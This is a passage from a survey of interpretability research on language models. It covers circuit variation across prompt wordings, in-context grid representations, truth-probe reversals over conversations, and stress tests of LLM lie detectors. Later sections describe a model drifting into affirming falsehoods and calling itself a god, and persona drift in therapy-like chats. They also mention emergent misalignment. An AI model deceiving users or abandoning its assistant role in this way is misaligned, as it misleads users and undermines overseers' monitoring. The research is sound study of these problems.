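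They counted a transfer as a failure when the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the second version's own circuit by more than expected from chance variation in the test prompts. The table shows the results for 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
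| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms. A transfer that works in only one direction is harder to interpret, because the first version's mechanism may include everything the second needs, or the two mechanisms may be different but partly overlap.

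Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some versions of the task change which item the question is about, and this is a larger change than rewording. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits the earlier evidence that models use several mechanisms to retrieve bound entities, and that how much they rely on each depends on position in the list.

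The test for failure also accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used for the search. A different sample of search prompts might have produced different edges, so failures near the threshold may reflect an unstable search.

Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. Two circuits can share many edges and still lack something needed for the other version.

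A circuit can also have high faithfulness while combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search on mixed prompts had combined these two circuits. Of the edges it found, 28 per cent were in both, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit.

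The same could happen with two wordings of one task. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. In all seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping mostly separated the two versions. In four of those pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly covered different versions. Random groups showed such a boundary in two. For the other pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

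### One head, different signals

The same edge can carry different information on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for tracing this information. ACC++ looks for signals, the parts of earlier components' outputs that cause a head to attend where it does.

Leaving aside scaling, a head's score for position $j$ is $x_t^{\top}\Omega x_j$, where $\Omega = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ combines its query and key matrices. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this score into simple terms:

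$$s_{t,j} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_t)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the current position with a direction $v_k$ at the earlier one, with weight $\sigma_k$. The residual stream $x_t$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs $o_i$, so component $i$ contributes $\sigma_k(u_k \cdot o_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the score through term $k$. Its output along $u_k$ is therefore a candidate signal. The same reasoning applies to $v_k$ at the earlier position.

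ACC++ estimates how much each candidate signal affects the attention weight, then removes the signals one at a time, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head scores "Mary" 3 and "John" 0, which gives "Mary" 95 per cent of the attention. Removing a signal that contributes 2.5 to the score for "Mary" lowers that score to 0.5 and the weight to 62 per cent. Removing a second signal, which contributes 1.5, lowers them to −1 and 27 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, both signals become edges of the circuit. The method then applies the same procedure to the heads that produced them.

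The method uses one run of the model on one prompt, without a corrupted version of the prompt or an average over prompts. The result depends on the choice of threshold, and the method does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal.

Whether rewording a prompt changes the circuit can depend on the model. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly, using 15 wordings and both name orders (ABBA and BABA). In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order and showed no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on features of the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

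Many signals in GPT-2 small were the same for both name orders. The main exception was at head 9 of layer 9, a name mover that copies the answer to the final position. It did this for both orders, but the signals it received at the final "to" pointed in partly opposite directions.

Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe these signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attended to that name. Choosing the second name works in BABA sentences like this one, but it would select the giver in an ABBA sentence. There, the name mover received signals with more general descriptions, about words that repeat or mirror an earlier structure.

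The descriptions are tentative. Only 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random ones. But the difference between the signals does not depend on these descriptions, and it is a clear case of context changing what a head receives while its function stays the same, much as the pronoun-selection heads responded differently to "sister" and "bike".

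Translation has a similar effect. Franco and colleagues traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The languages shared components, but the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals were specific to a language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed most. Circuits tended to differ more between languages that differ more in grammar (correlation 0.83) or are more distantly related (0.88), but four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

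### Components that serve every task

A model may process two wordings differently even if they use the same components, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) suggests. Li and Subramani tested circuits for consistency, meaning that the same components recur across a task's prompts, and for specificity, meaning that those components matter more to that task than to others. The tests covered six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

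For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers took the 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity is the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and once with individual MLP neurons, and scored the parts with both EAP-IG and RelP.

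| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (points of accuracy) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity (points of accuracy) | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were therefore consistent but barely specific. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were inconsistent but specific, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

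One reason is that some components are useful for almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to an attention sink. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP.

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Comparing the circuits for two wordings is therefore meaningful only if both come from the same method. Even then, if the components of two EAP-IG circuits overlap by 0.56, the circuits are no more similar than those for different tasks.

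Li and Subramani did not test rewording separately, but their results help explain how studies can disagree about it. Similarly, the choice between two methods of selecting attention heads affected whether instructions and examples seemed to use the same ones.

### Rewording an instruction to a judge

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) compared components and edges on the same reworded prompts. They studied models that grade text, for example by rating from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence is.

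One rewording changed only the instruction, from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". A second also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows the percentage overlap between the original and reworded circuits, each with 100 edges. The column for random halves shows the overlap between two circuits for the original wording, each found using half of the prompts.

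| Model and task | Random halves: edges | New instruction: edges | New instruction: components | New labels too: edges | New labels too: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76 | 68 | 76 | 50 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75 | 60 | 74 | 32 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 62 | 74 | 83 | 48 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35 | 56 | 63 | 34 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77 | 59 | 61 | 46 | 60 |
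| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 65 | 54 | 58 | 43 | 62 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit's edges about as much as resampling the data. This is roughly true on average, but on the similarity task, edge overlap in both models was at least 15 percentage points lower between rewordings than between random halves of the data. Each half contained fewer than 100 prompts, which probably lowered the overlap between halves, so the comparison may understate the effect of rewording.

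Renaming the labels reduced edge overlap by a further 10 to 28 points. Component overlap fell less, and in Gemma-3-12B on entailment it rose slightly. But the remaining component overlap is weak evidence that the model still performed the same computation, because circuits for different tasks overlap about as much. In Gemma-3-12B, 200-edge circuits for reworded prompts with new labels shared about 58 per cent of their components with the original circuits, while circuits for different grading tasks shared 49 to 62 per cent.

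Asking for a different kind of answer had a more specific effect. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues analysed 17 attention heads in the model's grammar circuits. Three served both formats, nine served only ratings, and five served only yes/no answers. Some of the format-specific heads were in the final layers, where they turned the judgement into a number or a word.

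Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the shared components carry the judgement by copying those components' activations from a prompt with a high rating into a yes/no or similar prompt that the model would have answered negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99 per cent of cases on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 97 per cent of cases on the similarity task but in at most about 5 per cent on the others. The researchers think that Gemma's output heads do not use the copied signal, but they acknowledge that the shared components may instead represent the judgement differently for each format.

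### When is a different circuit a real difference?

Evidence that two wordings use different circuits is convincing when their circuits overlap less than those found by repeated searches on one wording, using the same method and circuit size. The two subject–verb groups in GPT-2 small meet this standard because circuits agreed within each group. The split between name orders is convincing for a similar reason. The evidence for a reworded instruction to a judge is mixed, because edge overlap was lower than between random halves in four of the six cases and higher in two. When labels were renamed, edge overlap was lower in all six cases, though in one by only about a point.

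What counts as a change depends on the level of description. The subject–verb groups differ in their edges, so the model routes information differently. The name mover in GPT-2 small keeps its function across both name orders but responds to different signals. A list of components would not show this change, and neither would a list of edges if the same heads sent the new signals. Neurons can reveal finer differences, but so few recur across prompts of a single task that a change of neurons between two wordings is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

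## Does a long context reorganise how words are represented?

A long text can change how a model's vectors for ordinary words relate to one another. Researchers disagree about whether the model is building a map of the structure behind the text or the pattern is a side effect of copying nearby words.

### Words on a grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. A random walk that moved at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour produced texts such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". They gave Llama-3.1-8B these texts with no description of the grid. The model's task, which they call in-context graph tracing, was to predict a valid next word.

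The researchers averaged the model's residual stream vectors for each word over the last 50 tokens as it read. They then plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. In layer 26 of 32, the points came to form a recognisable grid as the walk grew longer. Words arranged in a ring gave a similar result. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

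The new structure can appear alongside the old one instead of replacing it. Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle, so Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order around a ring. The usual circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order.

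### Measuring the change

Dirichlet energy measures how well the vectors fit the grid. If $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, the energy is

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2.$$

The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It is zero if every word has the same vector, so researchers often divide it by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of vectors.

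Accuracy here means the total probability the model gives to valid next words. Words on the grid have three neighbours on average, so spreading probability evenly over all 16 words would give an accuracy of about 19 per cent.

As the context grew, the energy fell to a minimum, and accuracy began to rise quickly shortly afterwards. In a later replication, accuracy reached about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 tokens. The rise came later on larger grids. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. The order of events is weak evidence for this, since the same attention heads could cause both changes at different speeds.

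They also considered whether the model simply repeats neighbours it has seen. If it needed to see a word only once, and each of $n$ words were equally likely at every step, its accuracy after $l$ tokens would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

For 25 words and 50 tokens, that is 87 per cent. Neither this curve nor one that required two appearances matched the model, whose accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. The result counts against perfect copying after one or two appearances, but it doesn't rule out heads that copy weakly until there have been many repetitions.

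### Copying and blending

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the blog track of the ICLR conference, argues that copying is enough. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so any word that followed "apple" before is a valid continuation the next time "apple" appears. Induction circuits make exactly this kind of prediction. Arditi tested the idea by zeroing heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

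| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the average vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

Without the induction heads, the model predicted badly although the grid was still there. A visible grid is therefore not enough for good predictions.

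Previous-token heads could produce the grid by blending each word's vector with information about the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, a word's average vector becomes its own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$.

Take three words on a line, A–B–C, whose vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every pair starts at a squared distance of 2. Blending gives

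$$\tilde a = a + b, \qquad \tilde b = b + \tfrac12(a + c), \qquad \tilde c = c + b.$$

The difference between $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ is $\tfrac12(a - c)$, so their squared distance is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$. The squared distance between $\tilde b$ and $\tilde c$ is the same, so neighbours have moved closer together. The difference between the two ends, $\tilde a$ and $\tilde c$, is $a - c$, so their squared distance is still 2. The energy, which counts each link twice, falls from 8 to 2, and the neighbouring pairs' share of the total squared distance falls from two-thirds to one-third.

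When Arditi applied one round of blending to 16 random vectors, the vectors formed a clear 4 × 4 grid in their first two principal components. Real activations also fitted this account, because when "math" followed "plane", its vectors tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

At any single position, however, the preceding word is only one of the current word's neighbours in the grid. The vector at B is $b + a$ after A and $b + c$ after C, and only the average contains both $a$ and $c$. Part of the grid in the plots may therefore come from averaging, and the model need not represent the whole grid at any one position.

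### Why does the grid appear late?

Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Having more occurrences to average can't fully explain this delay, because Park and colleagues always average over a 50-token window. Arditi doesn't explain the delay either, and notes that real heads transform what they copy, whereas the toy model adds the neighbour's vector unchanged.

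In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a fuller theory in which many layers repeatedly blend neighbours. They assume that heads attend to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours, to all words or to an attention sink. These four patterns account for more than 70 per cent of attention connections in the real model they examined. Under their assumptions, the vector at position $k$ comes within $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ of a fixed vector for that word, where $\gamma$ is a constant, so quadrupling the length of the text halves this bound.

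Each layer then blends these fixed vectors again, which preserves patterns that change gradually across the grid and removes those that differ sharply between neighbours. Suppose one entry of the vectors has the values (1, 0, −1) along the line A–B–C. Blending leaves these values unchanged, but it turns the alternating values (1, −1, 1) into (0, 0, 0). The energy falls without reaching zero because the gradual patterns survive.

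The theory predicts that models tolerate occasional errors in the walk. Yang and colleagues tested this by making 1 per cent of steps jump to a random word. Once the context was long enough, the model's predictions contained no invalid steps. But the theory assumes the attention patterns, so it does not explain how heads come to attend to the right neighbours. Its bound also shrinks smoothly, whereas accuracy rises in two phases.

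### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues tried to move the last word in the context to another word's position on the grid by changing only the first two principal components of its vector to match the other word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without the change and 16 per cent with a random change. Changing three components raised the figure to 68 per cent.

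Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, instead deleted a three-dimensional subspace that held most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20 per cent, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the prediction.

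Both experiments are evidence that the geometry is more than a by-product, but they don't show that the model uses it as a map. After blending, B's vector contains parts of A and C, so moving another vector towards B may raise the scores of A and C directly.

If a model can use its map of the grid, it should also be able to answer other questions about the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. They first varied only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it formed the start of their own reply, but often failed when it appeared in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The grid was at least as clear in the vectors when the walk was in the user's message.

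Reliance on copying could explain this gap. At the last word of the walk, an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. When the reply begins a few tokens later, the current token is part of the chat format, so the head has no earlier successor to look up.

Their second task, adaptive world modelling, gave the models a walk and then examples of a rule, such as "move two places down". The two words in each example are never adjacent in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer from it. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40 per cent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely inert, meaning the model encodes the grid but can't use it for a new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading reasoning models of 2025, did better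 when the words lay on a line but still did poorly on grids.

Demonstrations in the prompt can make the representations usable. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task, "move two places right", with fruit names. The prompt included up to 32 complete demonstrations before the real question, each with its own arrangement of fruits, walk and solved examples. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three demonstrations and found little benefit.

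The demonstrations did not make the graph clearer. In three Qwen3 models, a probe could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without them, and the energy hardly changed. But the information moved to nearly perpendicular directions. Probes fitted with demonstrations failed without them, even on the same walk. (Some directions for factuality also change their meaning during a conversation.)

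Matsutani and colleagues then removed the graph's directions, repeatedly refitting the probe to find any that remained. Compared with removing random directions, this harmed predictions more when the prompt included demonstrations. The model therefore relied more on the graph when other parts of the prompt showed how to use it. It is less certain that the move to new directions caused this change, because the demonstrations also altered other information the task needs.

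### Two graphs in one context

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for signs of both copying and structure inference by alternating between 100-token segments from two graphs, a grid and a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half the text, the average vectors in Llama-3.1-8B showed both structures, in what the researchers describe as orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend of the two.

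That argument is weak, because a blend of both sets of neighbours contains traces of both graphs, and principal components are always perpendicular. The energy measure does not clearly support a growing structure either. On the ring, it was 0.79 in a short context and 0.83 after 1,400 tokens, although a clearer ring should have lowered it.

They also patched activations between pairs of prompts that ended with the same word, one based on a grid and the other on a ring. Copying the final word's vector from the grid prompt into the ring prompt shifted the model's preference towards the grid's neighbours. The transfer was 60 per cent complete at layer 16, 86 per cent at layer 26 and 99 per cent at layer 30. This shows that the vector controls the prediction, but by layer 30 of 32 it holds a nearly finished prediction, so the patch would work whichever mechanism had produced it.

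To rule out copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues separately scored neighbours whose link to the last word never appeared in the ring prompt. From layer 26 on, the patch favoured these words too. But the patched vector came from the grid prompt, which may have contained those links, so the model could still have copied them. A stronger test would leave the links out of both prompts.

Steering provides better evidence for a general signal. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average final vector in ring contexts from the average in grid contexts, then added the difference to the vectors in new ring contexts. At the highest strength tested, this recovered 45 per cent of the gap between ring and grid preferences, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels recovered at most 2 per cent. Adding the difference had much less effect on links that the context had not shown. They conclude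 that copying and structure inference operate in parallel. This fits the results, but their experiments don't yet separate the two contributions.

### Beyond the grid

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li et al., 2026) came closer to ruling out exact copying. Each position on a hidden 4 × 4 grid stood for four words with related meanings, and each time a walk reached a position, the model saw one of the four at random. When tested on word pairs withheld from the context, Gemma-2-27B still gave higher scores to words from neighbouring positions than to other words, though the difference was smaller than for pairs it could have seen. An induction head that matches only identical words can't produce this result, but one that also matches similar words might, without needing a map of the grid.

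Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether other kinds of text change the geometry. They measured the curvature of the path that the vectors trace from one token to the next. Curvature is the average angle between successive steps, so a straight path has a curvature of 0. On a 6 × 6 grid, the path became straighter in the middle layers as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, while the scores of valid neighbours rose.

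Ordinary prose also produced straighter paths than the same words in random order. But that comparison did not vary the length of the context, and the straightness of a path is a different property from the closeness of neighbours in a grid. The result therefore supports a link between geometry and predictable text, but it doesn't show that long prose rearranges words as the random walks do.

Few-shot prompts showed a different pattern. When the task was naming capitals, the path through the formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answers did not. On riddles, the path through the answers became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues infer that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. Their evidence comes from one family of models and is correlational, so straightening may accompany good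 predictions without causing them.

A model can also learn new relations from a very short text. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a text about another family, in which Eve was Daisy's daughter. The models that could do the task treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the new vectors had carried over Eve's name but not her relation to Daisy.

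Qin and colleagues found that a name and its role combine roughly by addition:

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s),$$

where $a(n,s)$ is the set of vectors for name $n$ in role $s$. Blending on the grid likewise adds information about a word's relations to the word's own vector, although the relations there come from the walk and not from explicit statements. The models stored the family mainly as separate links between pairs, and combined the links when a question required it. They could therefore work out that Alice was Carol's grandmother without first placing everyone on a single map.

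## Can a conversation change what an internal direction measures?

On the word grids, context changed how a model's vectors related to one another. A conversation can also change which side of a fixed direction a vector falls on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. By the end of some conversations, answers on the topic under discussion had switched sides, but answers about general facts mostly had not.

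### The margin score

The researchers prepared yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" written in as its own reply, and recorded the residual stream at that word. This let them see how the model represented answers it would not have given itself. They then fitted a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space.

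If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

Suppose the true answer to one question scores 3 before a conversation and the false answer scores −2. The margin for that question is $3 - (-2) = 5$. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the margin is $-1 - 2 = -3$, and the probe now ranks the false answer as more factual. The overall margin sums the margins of many questions, so it can stay positive even if a few reverse, as when margins of −3 and 5 add up to 2.

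### Opposite day

The first test used three short exchanges. The user announced that it was opposite day, and the model then gave false answers to two questions, saying, for instance, that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After these exchanges, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction fitted to separate ethical from unethical answers also reversed.

The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 12 per cent in this context. The direction may therefore have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which in ordinary chats is nearly always the true one. To separate truth from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe on questions asked with and without the opposite-day exchanges, and labelled the answers by their truth in both cases. A direction that only tracked the expected answer would misclassify most of the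 opposite-day examples. The conversation results below use the refitted direction.

### Two conversations

The researchers replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, though it had written neither. One was a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. After each turn, the researchers measured the margin for generic questions and for questions on the conversation's topic.

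In both conversations, the margin for the topic questions went from positive to negative, and the margin for generic questions stayed positive. The table shows the percentage of the model's own answers that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
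| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

On opposite day, the direction reversed for everything. After the chakras conversation, it still put true answers about science on the true side but put true answers about chakras on the false side. It had stopped matching the truth on one subject rather than changing its meaning entirely. The drop in the model's accuracy about its own identity suggests that the effect can spread somewhat beyond that subject.

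For the consciousness questions, the "factual" answer denies subjective experience, but that denial is open to dispute. The chakras conversation is better evidence because its questions have clearer right answers.

The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where factuality was readable, starting about a third of the way through the network. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4-billion one showed little change, perhaps because it uses context less. In Qwen3 14B, Lampinen and colleagues could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model answered the consciousness questions no better than chance even without a conversation. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labelled answers. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts, so whether those facts appear stable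 depends partly on how the researcher finds the direction.

### Who appears to be speaking

Replaying someone else's words might have caused the reversal, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation live, repeating the user's side as closely as Gemma's own replies allowed. The margin reversed in much the same way.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved when the user asked for science fiction and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved it more, but still far less than the conversations did. Apparently, having a claim in the context is not enough to move the margin much, and it seems to matter whether the model has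 spoken as someone who holds that claim. However, the stories differed from the conversations in content as well as framing.

One further exchange partly reversed the change. The user told the model it had been under evaluation and asked it to review the chakras conversation, and the model's scripted reply criticised its earlier answers. The topic margin moved substantially back towards the truth but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, although accuracy on them stayed at about 95 per cent.

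The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer. Adding a vector in that direction normally pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector pushed it towards "no" on questions about chakras, though after the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "yes". Because this direction was fitted at a different token position from the factuality direction, the experiment does not show that the factuality direction controls the model's answers.

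### Belief, role or a faulty probe

The reversal has three possible explanations. The model may now believe the claims about chakras, meaning it would rely on them in other reasoning. It may be playing a character who affirms them. Or the probe may always have measured something that accompanies factuality in short texts, rather than factuality itself.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. The argument between two copies of the model supports them, since a settled belief should not reverse whenever the speaker changes. But the probe's readings would also reverse if it measured what the current speaker would affirm rather than what the model believes. Role-play and a faulty probe may therefore both be part of the explanation.

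#### Probes that measure something else

Several truth probes measure something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models one-line prompts to act as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then inserted true and false answers under the same prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" ranked the true answer above the false one in only 33% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

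In another test, the right answer to each question broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the exception tended to give inverted results on other tests. A probe trained on true and false statements in chats scored only 0.11 because it had learned to detect obedience, which usually coincided with truth in its training data.

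Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including cases where the system prompt required the wrong answer. Under the character prompts, it scored 0.976 in Llama and at least 0.90 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues studied. So even while playing a character, the models still carried information about what they would normally treat as true. This is evidence against a change in belief, at least after a single prompt.

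The refitted direction in the conversation study had a similar safeguard, training on opposite-day answers, but it still reversed. The two probes differ in their training questions and the token they read, and the conversations ran for several turns instead of one. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation would help to show whether the probe or the conversation explains the different results. If its scores stayed correct, the reversal was due to the earlier probe. If they reversed too, a conversation can affect the scores in a way that a character prompt does not.

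A probe can also respond to whether the model keeps its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to tell correct from incorrect first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both at first and when asked again. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so it did not simply track truth. The pattern held on new questions in this model but not in four others, so it is more a warning about frozen probes than a general explanation.

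#### Tests of belief

A belief should survive a challenge and affect other conclusions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests for both in models playing historical figures. It compares false statements the figure would have accepted with false statements on the same topics the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light waves.

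In Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts and sets of 32 biographical questions and answers raised the truth scores of accepted falsehoods relative to rejected ones, but the two groups' scores stayed close together. Fine-tuning on in-character answers did little more, raising the scores of accepted falsehoods by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended these claims 14 per cent of the time, and they reasoned from them when answering 35 per cent of follow-up questions.

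Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in general, had a larger effect, moving falsehoods about historical atrocities up by 0.28. Across 13 categories of false statement, the model defended its claims 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. Training can therefore produce something closer to a changed belief than the historical prompts did. But those prompts did not include several turns in which the model had argued for the claims, so the effect of such conversations remains untested. Running the same two tests after the chakras conversation would help show whether the model was only playing a role, especially if the follow-up question called for an answer outside that role. If the model still used the claims there, it would have changed in a deeper sense.

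### Drift along the Assistant Axis

The role-play explanation also needs a way to measure the role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant, and averaged its activations over its responses as each character. They then subtracted the average for all fully played characters from the average for the model's default behaviour. An activation's projection onto the resulting direction shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

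Other language models then acted as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three simulated users.

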